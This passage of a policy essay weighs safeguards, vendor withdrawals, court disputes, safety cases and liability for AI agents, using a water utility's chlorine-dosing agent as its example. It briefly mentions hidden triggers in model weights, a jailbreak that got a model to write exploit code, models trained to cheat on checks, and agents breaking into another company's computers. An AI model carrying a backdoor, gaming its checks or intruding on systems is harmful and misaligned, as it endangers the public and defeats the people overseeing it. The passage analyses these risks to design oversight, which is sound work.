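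| Hidden trigger in the weights | May miss it | Might spot a pattern across customers | Limits the dose, not the advice | Keeps the trigger; cutting the internet link stops leaks |
| Thief uses the utility's login | Model may refuse harmful requests | Can compare accounts and close them | Limits any dose the thief sends | Removes the vendor account, but the utility must guard its own |
| Flow meter reads double | No effect | No effect | Lets it through | No effect |

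The utility needs an independent chlorine sensor to protect against the faulty meter. No AI company or cloud provider can supply that protection by improving its own product.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet run the same high-stakes tasks with each layer alone and with the layers combined. Li and colleagues compared sets of written instructions, Dobrin and Chmiel tested one enforcement program, and Gray Swan compared models. Thaman comes closest, having tested both different models and environments hardened to make cheating more difficult, but did not test a vendor's account monitoring or a separate approval program at a plant.

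A better experiment would test all eight on-off combinations of three layers: stronger safety training, vendor-style filters and outside enforcement. Researchers could get two levels of training from a developer that publishes intermediate versions of its model, as the makers of Apertus do. Running ControlBench's 900 tasks under each combination would take 7,200 runs. At 15 minutes per run and five runs at a time, which is how Li and colleagues ran the agent without add-ons, this would take about 15 days, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

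Testing the layers together would show whether they protect independently. Suppose the agent fails on 60% of tasks with no layers, 12% with stronger training alone and 6% with outside enforcement alone. Training cuts failures to a fifth and enforcement cuts them to a tenth, so independent layers should together cut them to a fiftieth, or 1.2%, which is about 11 tasks out of 900. If the agent failed on 45, researchers would know that the layers shared a weakness, and they could read those 45 records to find it.

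Researchers could test how much protection hosting adds by running the same weights in a vendor's data centre and on a local server, with and without the vendor's monitoring. Answers to ordinary dosing prompts should match if the settings are the same. It would be more useful to compare responses to stolen logins and attacks spread over several accounts, where the vendor's ability to see activity across more accounts ought to help. Only a vendor could run those attack tests at a realistic scale.

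For the water utility, the tasks would have to include a simulated plant with drifting sensors, jammed valves and doses that are wrong but permitted. Even 900 tasks without a failure would show only that the combination fails less than about once in 300, so the dose cap would still need its own 6,000 tests. The researchers would also have to count the good doses each combination refused, because a system that blocked every change by the agent would pass every test of restraint but be useless to the plant.

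## Who can withdraw a system or restrict its use

No combination of layers helps a plant that has lost its model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In a separate dispute, it tried to push the company out of military work because Anthropic would not allow two uses of its technology.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

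At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern.

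Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company disabled both models for all customers when the order banned only foreigners from using them. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It left its other models running.

Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government could check the result itself.

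On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July, although Anthropic gave no fixed date for customers using the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to tell the government about any malicious activity, to search for security risks and to help write standards for later models.

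The service customers got back included a new Anthropic filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This would probably affect an engineer maintaining the water utility's connecting software more than the dosing agent. The utility should still repeat a sample of its tests before letting the agent resume.

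If the utility had rented Fable 5, the letter would have arrived at 11:21 on a Friday night in central Europe. At 27 proposals a day, the plant would have missed about 500 before access returned. Better identity checks at Anthropic would not have helped, because the utility's engineers are foreign nationals under the order. Older Anthropic models kept working throughout, so the utility could have switched to one if it had already tested it.

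### Government approval in practice

The withdrawal came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order told an NSA-led group to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) says the process ran informally for its first eight weeks, without published criteria or defined timelines. During that period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to vetted partners.

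The White House has since said that it will keep the framework secret. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

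Few of these critics object to review itself. De Mooy considers it reasonable for models with advanced hacking abilities, and points out that governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She wants published thresholds, like those that set how strong an encryption product could be before exporters needed permission. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

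Published thresholds would also help the water utility. If it knew that only models above a certain level of hacking ability faced review, it could choose one well below that level, since dosing chlorine requires no hacking ability. Without thresholds, it can only guess which models might face review. The newest and most capable models are the most likely to, so an operator with a simple task has a reason besides price to avoid them.

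### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The second dispute, over restrictions that the vendor wanted to keep, began in autumn 2025, before the first. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It now wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

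The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

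After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed within days.

The dispute immediately affected other federal operators that had no part in it. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. On 2 March the health department was asking staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", information that an operator would prefer to have before such an order. A supplier to the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model.

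The Pentagon itself moved more slowly. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the move to other vendors was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports. Michael said the change had caused minimal disruption, though he had also written the memorandum justifying the designation. Getting that far took four months, even with several large vendors competing for the work, which suggests that operators can't count on changing suppliers in a few days.

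### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising them and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also found that the designation before her broke the law it relied on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

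The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law has broader wording. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage that the law mentions beside it.

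The D.C. Circuit accepted that the San Francisco court could reasonably read the law in its own case more narrowly. But the two courts conflict on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was punished for refusing to accept the contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude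 out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Nearly every vendor in this debate can cut off nonpaying customers and sends out updates.

### What the vendor could switch off

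The Pentagon's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no explanation in the government's record of how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of the model before approving it. Anthropic would have to train a new model and have it approved before it could change anything.

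The same company therefore had very different powers over two groups of customers.

| Anthropic's power | Fable 5, hosted as a service | Claude Gov, on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Yes, as it did in June | No |
| See what users ask | Yes, with data kept for 30 days | No |
| Block a single request | Yes, with filters | No; a monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores |
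| Forbid a use by contract | Yes | Yes, but with no technical means of enforcing it |
| Train the model to refuse a task | Yes | Yes, before delivery |

The appeals court relied on the point in the last row. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear more restrictions. By August the government had shifted its argument from remote sabotage to the possibility of Anthropic quietly altering a model in advance.

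A model could contain a hidden trigger that ordinary tests miss. But this risk applies to every vendor that trains a model, as the government conceded when it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". If the government took the risk seriously, it would have to apply the same scrutiny to the vendors that replaced Anthropic.

The comparison gives the water utility a good reason to have the model delivered instead of renting access to it, but the utility would still need the vendor for the next version.

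### Who should decide what a model may do

A serious democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position. Voters choose the government, and legislatures and courts can restrain it, but nobody elects an AI company's managers. If every supplier could attach its own limits to lawful operations, military policy would depend partly on which company had won the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of this argument in February, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

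According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander under attack cannot wait for a vendor to respond, and neither could the utility's engineer at three in the morning if a chemistry filter were delaying an urgent dose.

Anthropic replied that a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the product can do. The maker of a chlorine pump may refuse to sell it for dosing medicines, even where the sale is legal, because the maker knows how far the pump's output drifts. Amodei told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered to help the department move to another vendor.

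This reply is better suited to weapons than to surveillance. The Pentagon could test whether a model identifies targets reliably, and if a later version did, the objection to using it in weapons would be much weaker. Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly because it believed AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. That is a claim about what the law should be, and a legislature has more standing to settle it than a company does. But people often don't know they are under surveillance and so cannot complain, which makes it more valuable for someone who does know to object.

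The government and the company could part ways without settling this argument. Judge Lin's ruling leaves the government free to decline a product that comes with conditions, and the company free to refuse to sell without them. She objected to the accompanying punishment, which affected agencies and contractors whose work had nothing to do with weapons.

A vendor's refusal restrains a customer less when competitors will do the same work. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, so its refusal mostly affected who would do the work. If all the leading vendors refused the same use, they would in effect ban it without a vote, and the armed forces would have a strong reason to train their own model.

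### Losing the vendor's veto

A state or utility that runs its own model is not subject to a vendor's veto, even in cases where the veto does some good. A 2025 incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows how the vendor's veto is connected to a model's refusal of individual prompts. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work. With an open-weight model on its own servers, the CDC could have removed the refusals without asking anyone, but anyone else with a copy could also have removed them, for any purpose.

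The water utility has less dangerous material, but it has hourly readings from household meters. These show when people get up, when they go on holiday and how many probably live at an address. A manager might want the model to pick out homes with more residents than the owner has declared and send the list to the tax office. A vendor's usage policy might forbid this, and the vendor might notice it through monitoring. On the utility's own server, the model does what the manager asks unless its training leads it to refuse, and the utility can retrain it to comply.

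Losing the vendor's power to restrict use matters less than it may seem, because that power was never a dependable safeguard. The vendor could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and a customer that dislikes one vendor's conditions can often find another vendor with fewer. A vendor may also forbid harmless uses, or change its mind when its owners change. But even a weak check gives some protection, so an institution that removes it should replace it. For the meter readings, the replacement could be a rule that the data protection officer must approve each new use, together with logs that go to someone outside the utility.

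The replacement has to be independent of whoever wants to use the system. A national AI service run by the same ministry as the police gives citizens little protection from the police, even if it fully protects the country from the US government. This is a stronger objection to control by states than by utilities, because regulators and courts oversee utilities.

### When the local site fails

Local systems also break down, and some threats are worse for them. In March 2026, strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Changing the supplier or its nationality would not have protected a customer whose computers were in those buildings. A Gulf bank that kept all its data in the country, by choice or by law, would have exposed both its main system and its backup to the same war.

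A rule that data must stay in the country can therefore conflict with the need to keep a copy somewhere safe. One compromise is to store an encrypted copy abroad and keep the key at home. The foreign host then cannot read the data, and the bank can restart elsewhere. The bank would need permission for this in advance, because a legislature is unlikely to amend a data law during an attack.

The utility is more likely to face a flood than a missile, but the arithmetic is similar. In an invented example, it runs its model on two servers, each out of order 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If they are in the same basement, and a flood every 50 years disables both for 30 days, flooding adds an average of more than 14 hours a year. Moving one server to another building would prevent far more downtime than adding a third to the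 basement.

### A continuity plan for the water utility

The utility should first plan to keep the water safe even if every AI model stops working. It can then consider how much AI advice is worth keeping, and at what price.

On the night of 12 June, the agent sends a prompt and gets no answer. The approval program receives no proposal, and after a few minutes the controller automatically applies its preset dose of 2.0 mg/L. In the morning, the engineer checks the outlet by hand and switches to the conventional controller.

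If that controller also failed, the plant could stay on the preset dose for the whole nineteen days. Assuming the agent's doses average 1.6 mg/L, the preset would use an extra 3.6 kilograms of chlorine a day at 9,000 cubic metres of water daily, or 68 kilograms in all. At €3 a kilogram, that costs about €200. The preset would also empty a 400-kilogram store in 22 days, rather than the 28 it lasts at the agent's average dose, so someone must remember to bring the next delivery forward.

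Staff need to practice manual operation, so the utility could switch the agent off without warning for one day each quarter. The agent would make about 108 fewer of its 10,000 proposals a year, and the utility would learn which staff still know what to do without it.

The utility should next add a second supplier, based outside the United States so that it isn't subject to an order like June's. At the rates assumed earlier, renting one model costs €600 a year, so sending every prompt to a second one in shadow mode costs another €600. This gives the utility a tested replacement that can take over within minutes.

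A local model on the utility's own machines is much harder to justify for this task, because it would cost about €55,000 a year. If a withdrawal like June's happened every five years, the utility would pay €275,000 for each nineteen-day outage, or nearly €14,500 for each day of AI advice, to avoid about €200 of extra chlorine and some complaints about the taste. Sharing the machines with nine other utilities would lower the cost, but not enough to justify it. It would be cheaper to store the weights of a tested open-weight model and arrange in advance to rent a domestic computer when both suppliers are unavailable.

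| Time since the model stopped | What sets the dose | What the utility must have ready | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The controller's preset | A preset that suits the season | Disconnect the agent without warning |
| Hours | The conventional controller, with an engineer checking by hand | Trained staff and enough chlorine | One day without the agent each quarter |
| A day or more | The second supplier's model | A year of shadow results and a current account | Let it propose the doses for a week |
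| Weeks, with both suppliers gone | A stored open-weight model on a rented domestic machine | The weights, the test cases and a rental agreement | Start it from the stored copy once a year |

The table would look different for a service with no good manual substitute. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans and has let half its radiologists go has no preset to return to, so it might be willing to pay €14,500 a day for a local model.

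The plan must also cover models that the utility doesn't know it uses. Its billing software or leak detector may depend on the same vendor. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members faced this problem when Anthropic's work was embedded in products they sold to the government, and National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic to be safe. An equipment maker that sells to both the Pentagon and the utility might do the same, and the utility would then lose a feature because of a dispute in another country over surveillance.

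### What a contract can add

Most vendors' standard terms leave this risk with the customer, according to Solicitors Journal (2026), which draws on a study of AI contracts by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. The second column below lists terms it found common, and the third lists what the utility might ask for instead.

| Event | Common standard term | What the utility could ask for |
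|---|---|---|
| A government order stops the service | The vendor is excused, while the customer usually keeps paying | Prompt notice, a duty to try to restore the service, and no fees meanwhile |
| The vendor wants to end the contract | It may do so whenever it likes | A year's notice and help with the move |
| The vendor changes its list of supported countries | It may do so during the contract | No removal of the utility's country unless the law requires it |
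| Export rules affect the model | The customer promises to comply | The vendor finds out which permits it needs and obtains them |

Solicitors Journal also suggests a right to leave without penalty if the agreed model becomes unavailable, and a lower fee if the vendor substitutes a weaker one. To guard against false alarms, the utility should add a clause requiring the vendor to telephone the duty engineer before suspending the account for suspected misuse, except while an attack is under way.

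None of these clauses would have kept Fable 5 running in June. Compensation for nineteen days of a €600 annual subscription would be only €31. Advance notice would help more, but the June order took effect immediately, leaving no time for it. Notice clauses mainly help with the vendor's own decisions, such as retiring an old model.

A customer that pays €600 a year will have trouble negotiating any terms, since vendors make exceptions for large or strategic deals. Fifty utilities buying together might negotiate better ones. Solicitors Journal tells lawyers to treat this as a business continuity problem first and a contract drafting problem second, and advises clients not to build a critical process around a single model.

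### What banks must already do

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function (Article 28). The bank must be able to stop using it without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, write the plan down, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Under Article 30, the contract must require the supplier to continue the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

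DORA does not cover water utilities, but the utility's plan would meet much of the same standard. The largest difference is the transition period, which a bank can demand because the law requires it, but which the utility would have to negotiate. That period helps when a supplier raises its prices or neglects its product, but not when the supplier's government forbids it to continue service. A bank therefore also needs a plan that works if the supplier's service stops immediately.

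Such a plan is harder for a bank than for a waterworks because of the volume of payments. Suppose a bank uses a rented model to screen a million payments a night for fraud. Without the model, simple rules flag 0.5% of them, or 5,000 payments, for human review. If the night shift can review 2,000, the backlog grows by 3,000 a night and reaches 57,000 after nineteen nights. Hiring more reviewers would take longer than the outage. The bank could release the payments and accept more fraud, or hold them and leave people unable to pay their rent. A second model, already tested on the bank's own payments, is therefore nearly essential for this work.

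## Who can show the system is safe, and who answers when it fails

A bank or water utility that switches to its second model during an outage has to show that this model is safe enough too. If the model then fails, someone has to explain why and compensate the people it harmed. Where the model runs affects how well anyone can show it is safe or explain a failure, because it determines which evidence people outside the vendor can examine.

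### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims about AI into types, including those that assert safety directly, those that hold only under stated constraints, and those that rest on the system's capabilities. A claim that a model is too weak to do harm may not hold for a stronger version. The utility would do better with a constrained claim that the agent causes at most one harmful overdose in 1,000 years as long as the dose cap is in place.

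The argument multiplies the number of hazardous doses the agent proposes by the fraction that get past the cap. The utility saw two such proposals in its first year, but the true average could be as high as six a year. At that rate the agent would propose 6,000 in 1,000 years, so the cap can fail on at most 1 in 6,000. Showing that takes about 18,000 failure-free tests, three times as many as if the utility could be sure the average was two. The limits on the proposal rate and the cap's failure rate each hold with 95% confidence, so a conclusion that needs both may hold with only 90%.

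The table lists what the case has to show, including a separate claim about doses that are too low.

| What the case has to show | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes at most six hazardous doses a year | A log of every proposal | Utility |
| The cap misses at most 1 in 6,000 of them | Test records and the cap's code | Utility |
| The agent has no other path to the pump | Wiring diagrams and a break-in test | Utility |
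| An alarm or a person catches a dose that is too low | Laboratory samples and records of drills | Utility |
| The model in use is the one the utility tested | Version records | Vendor |
| Training did not teach the model to cheat on checks | Training tasks and internal test results | Vendor |
| The model has no known fault that matters at this plant | Reports from other customers | Vendor |

To argue that the system is safe from overdoses, the utility needs little from the vendor except assurance that the model has not changed. The utility's own logs and tests of the cap support the rest of the argument, regardless of how the vendor trained the model. The cap doesn't prevent bad advice or doses that are too low, so the utility relies on the vendor's evidence for those risks. An operator with good limits outside the model therefore needs less evidence from its vendor.

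The vendor may have written its own safety case. In Lu and Bengio's proposed design, a system with its own safeguards can become one component of a larger system that also needs assurance, so the vendor's case could become one item of evidence in the utility's. They would also train their predictive model to treat a company's statement that its product is safe as evidence that the company made the statement, and to judge separately whether it is true. An assessor should treat the claims in the vendor's safety case the same way.

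### What an assessor can check in four arrangements

| Arrangement | Fix the version | Repeat a test | Read the logs | Inspect weights and training data | Learn of faults found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Only if the vendor offers fixed versions, and until it retires them | Until the version disappears | The utility's logs; the vendor's only with its consent | Only with the vendor's consent | The vendor often knows first, but may have no duty to tell |
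| Vendor's model in the operator's facility | Yes | Yes, while the licence lasts | Yes | Only if the vendor agrees | Through the vendor's notices, if the contract requires them |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Yes | Yes, and so can anyone else who downloads it | Yes | Weights yes, training data often not | From public reports that someone has to look for |
| Domestically trained model | Yes, if the laboratory supplies a copy | Yes, with that copy | Yes, if the operator runs it | Everything for an open model such as Apertus; otherwise by agreement | From the laboratory, but fewer users may find fewer faults |

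An assessor who has the weights can easily confirm that the deployed version is the one that was tested. A program computes a fingerprint of the weights file on the server, a short code that changes if anything in the file does, and the assessor compares it with the fingerprint in the test report. With a hosted model, the assessor has to trust the version's name. The vendor could change a filter or add an instruction without changing the name or the weights.

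An assessor may not know that a product contains a model. CISA and its partners advise operators to require a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components, and to find out where any AI models in the product are hosted. A utility that asked for this information when buying a pump controller could include any model the controller contains in its safety case.

Local arrangements do well on the first three checks but tend to do badly on the last. If a model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in a million prompts, a utility that sends 10,000 prompts a year would see it about once a century. Together, 1,000 such utilities using the same model would see it ten times a year, and a vendor that collected their reports could warn all of them within months.

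Lu and Bengio similarly argue that a single company or country sees too few accidents and near misses to recognise every new danger. They want countries to collect evidence in a common form, so that trusted organisations can combine it without revealing confidential details. This would give a self-hosting utility back some of the evidence it loses by leaving the vendor, provided other utilities report their mistakes too.

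### Updated models and frozen models

When a vendor replaces the model, part of the safety case still holds. The wiring is the same, and the cap has not changed, so its 18,000 tests still count. But the old log is no longer evidence of how often the agent proposes a hazardous dose, which is one of the two numbers multiplied in the safety case. More tests of the cap can make up for this only if the utility assumes a higher rate of hazardous proposals than the log showed. If it assumed 200 a year, for instance, the cap would need about 600,000 failure-free tests.

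Evidence that a system is safe can also go out of date even if nobody updates the system. CISA and its partners warn of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because its input data differ from its training data or because the plant has changed. If the town opens a new well whose water contains more iron, the same model may start to propose too little chlorine. The utility should retest the system whenever it adds a well, changes a sensor or rewrites a prompt.

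A utility that freezes its model, however, misses later corrections. Suppose one version sometimes reads "0,4", which is how many European countries write 0.4, as 4. It would overestimate the chlorine in the water tenfold and propose a lower dose, which the cap would allow. If the vendor found the fault at another utility and corrected it in the next version, a utility that had frozen the old version would still have the fault.

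A self-hosting utility can reduce this conflict by updating the weights separately from the software that runs them. It can install a security fix for the software and leave the tested weights alone, though it should repeat a sample of its tests because the software can affect the answers. A fault in the weights requires either new weights or a workaround, such as converting every comma to a point before the prompt reaches the model.

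### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an AI medical device, such as software that reads scans, normally has to submit it again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a change in the law in 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes they intend to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission.

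Such a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating the result and delivering the update. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. If a new version fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

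The water utility could write a similar plan for its agent. The plan would allow newer versions of the same vendor's model, but not a wider dose range or dosing without the engineer's approval. The utility would first test each new version on 1,000 stored cases, including some with freshly cleaned sensors and some with decimal commas. It would then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one, which would stay ready in case the utility had to switch back.

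If the new version makes 20 hazardous proposals a year instead of two, it still has about a one in five chance of getting through a 30-day shadow period without making any. Extending the period to 55 days cuts that chance to 5%. But a rule that rejected a version after a single hazardous proposal in those 55 days would have a 26% chance of rejecting one exactly as good as the old version. The stored cases help because they bring together difficult situations that the plant might otherwise meet only once in several years.

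The vendor would have to keep both versions available for about two months. If it retires the old one after 30 days' notice, the utility must either use an under-tested model or go without one, so the contract should require the overlap.

The FDA's method also relies on the plan's author controlling the changes. A device manufacturer that trains its own model can specify what it will change, but a utility that rents a model can only specify how it will test the updates it receives. A utility that runs an open-weight model is closer to the manufacturer's position because it decides when to retrain the model and on what data.

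*Europe's Next Sovereignty Frontier*, an unsigned concept note on the Futurium site, proposes authorising bounded tasks instead of general use of a model. Software would tie each approved task to permitted users, data, tools and "a specific sovereign model family or approved model version", and refuse any request outside those limits. Approving a whole family would let a new version into the plant without fresh evidence, unless the approval came with something like the FDA's protocol.

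### When an operator becomes the provider

EU law divides the duties for a high-risk system mainly between its provider and its operator. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must meet the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

Under Article 26, the operator must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, which at the utility would include readings from the flow meter. It must also monitor the system. If the system may present a risk, the operator must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.

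The operator must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Six months is too short for the utility's safety case. At two hazardous proposals a year, six months of logs would contain about one, so a utility that deleted older entries could never narrow its estimate.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, an operator takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

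- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

If the utility bought a finished dosing agent and used it as instructed, it would be only the operator. Retraining the agent's model on ten years of local records could make the utility the provider, if the retraining counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A supplier that had planned and assessed such retraining in advance could therefore keep its customers from becoming providers. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly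 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, much as the FDA's plans do.

The utility in the example built its agent by renting a general-purpose model and writing the connecting software itself. If the agent is high-risk, the utility is probably its provider as well as its operator. It would then have to document and assess a system whose most important component it cannot inspect.

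The Digital Omnibus strengthened one remedy for this. When an operator takes over the provider's role under Article 25, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in its standard terms.

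Another paragraph of Article 25 has no such exception. It requires anyone who supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the supplier will give. The utility would prefer to rely on this paragraph, and could argue that it built a new system from the vendor's model rather than changing the purpose of the vendor's system. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so a utility that downloads an open-weight model would need a written agreement with a developer that may never have heard of the utility.

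Official guidance does not yet resolve these questions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, but these cover the earlier question of which systems are high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

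Datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the provider classifies its own system, under the authorities' supervision. So a utility that built its own agent would be the first to decide whether the strict rules apply to it.

### Who pays for a bad dose

These duties determine who must prepare evidence, but not who compensates the victims. Suppose the agent proposes 1.0 mg/L throughout a warm week, the engineer approves every dose, and forty people fall ill. They would first seek compensation from the utility, which supplied the water. If the utility's contract limited the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the utility could recover up to €600 from the vendor.

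A draft US law would put more of the burden on developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

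Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, fits this description well. The warm week fits less well, because the model only proposed the doses and an engineer approved them. The human approval that the utility added for safety could therefore make it harder to hold the developer responsible.

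The rule would also be hard to apply to open-weight models. The developer decided how to train the model, so it has some responsibility for what the model does on the utility's server. But the developer cannot recall that copy, see how the utility uses it, or stop the utility from removing the dose cap. If developers were liable for every copy, they might test their models more carefully before release, or stop publishing the weights.

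The draft has one Republican sponsor and is far from becoming law. Hashim and colleagues call the timetable its biggest problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed a broader model law on product liability. It would treat a model's developer as its manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer that publishes weights can foresee that people will retrain them, so it would often stay responsible for a retrained model. Under Article 25, by contrast, a substantial modification can move the regulatory duties to the operator.

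Developers, distributors and operators could also be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of them. If a court found the vendor 70% responsible for the warm week and the utility 30%, the forty residents could collect everything from the utility, which would then have to recover the vendor's share. The model law would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, so the €600 limit might be void.

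In a companion proposal on catastrophic harm, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect while evidence of the design, training and safety choices stays inside developers' laboratories. It would therefore make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, takes a milder approach. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

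### When the operator judges itself

Local control gives the operator access to evidence, but this helps the public only if someone other than the operator also examines that evidence. Supporters often say that local control makes AI more accountable, but that depends on this outside examination.

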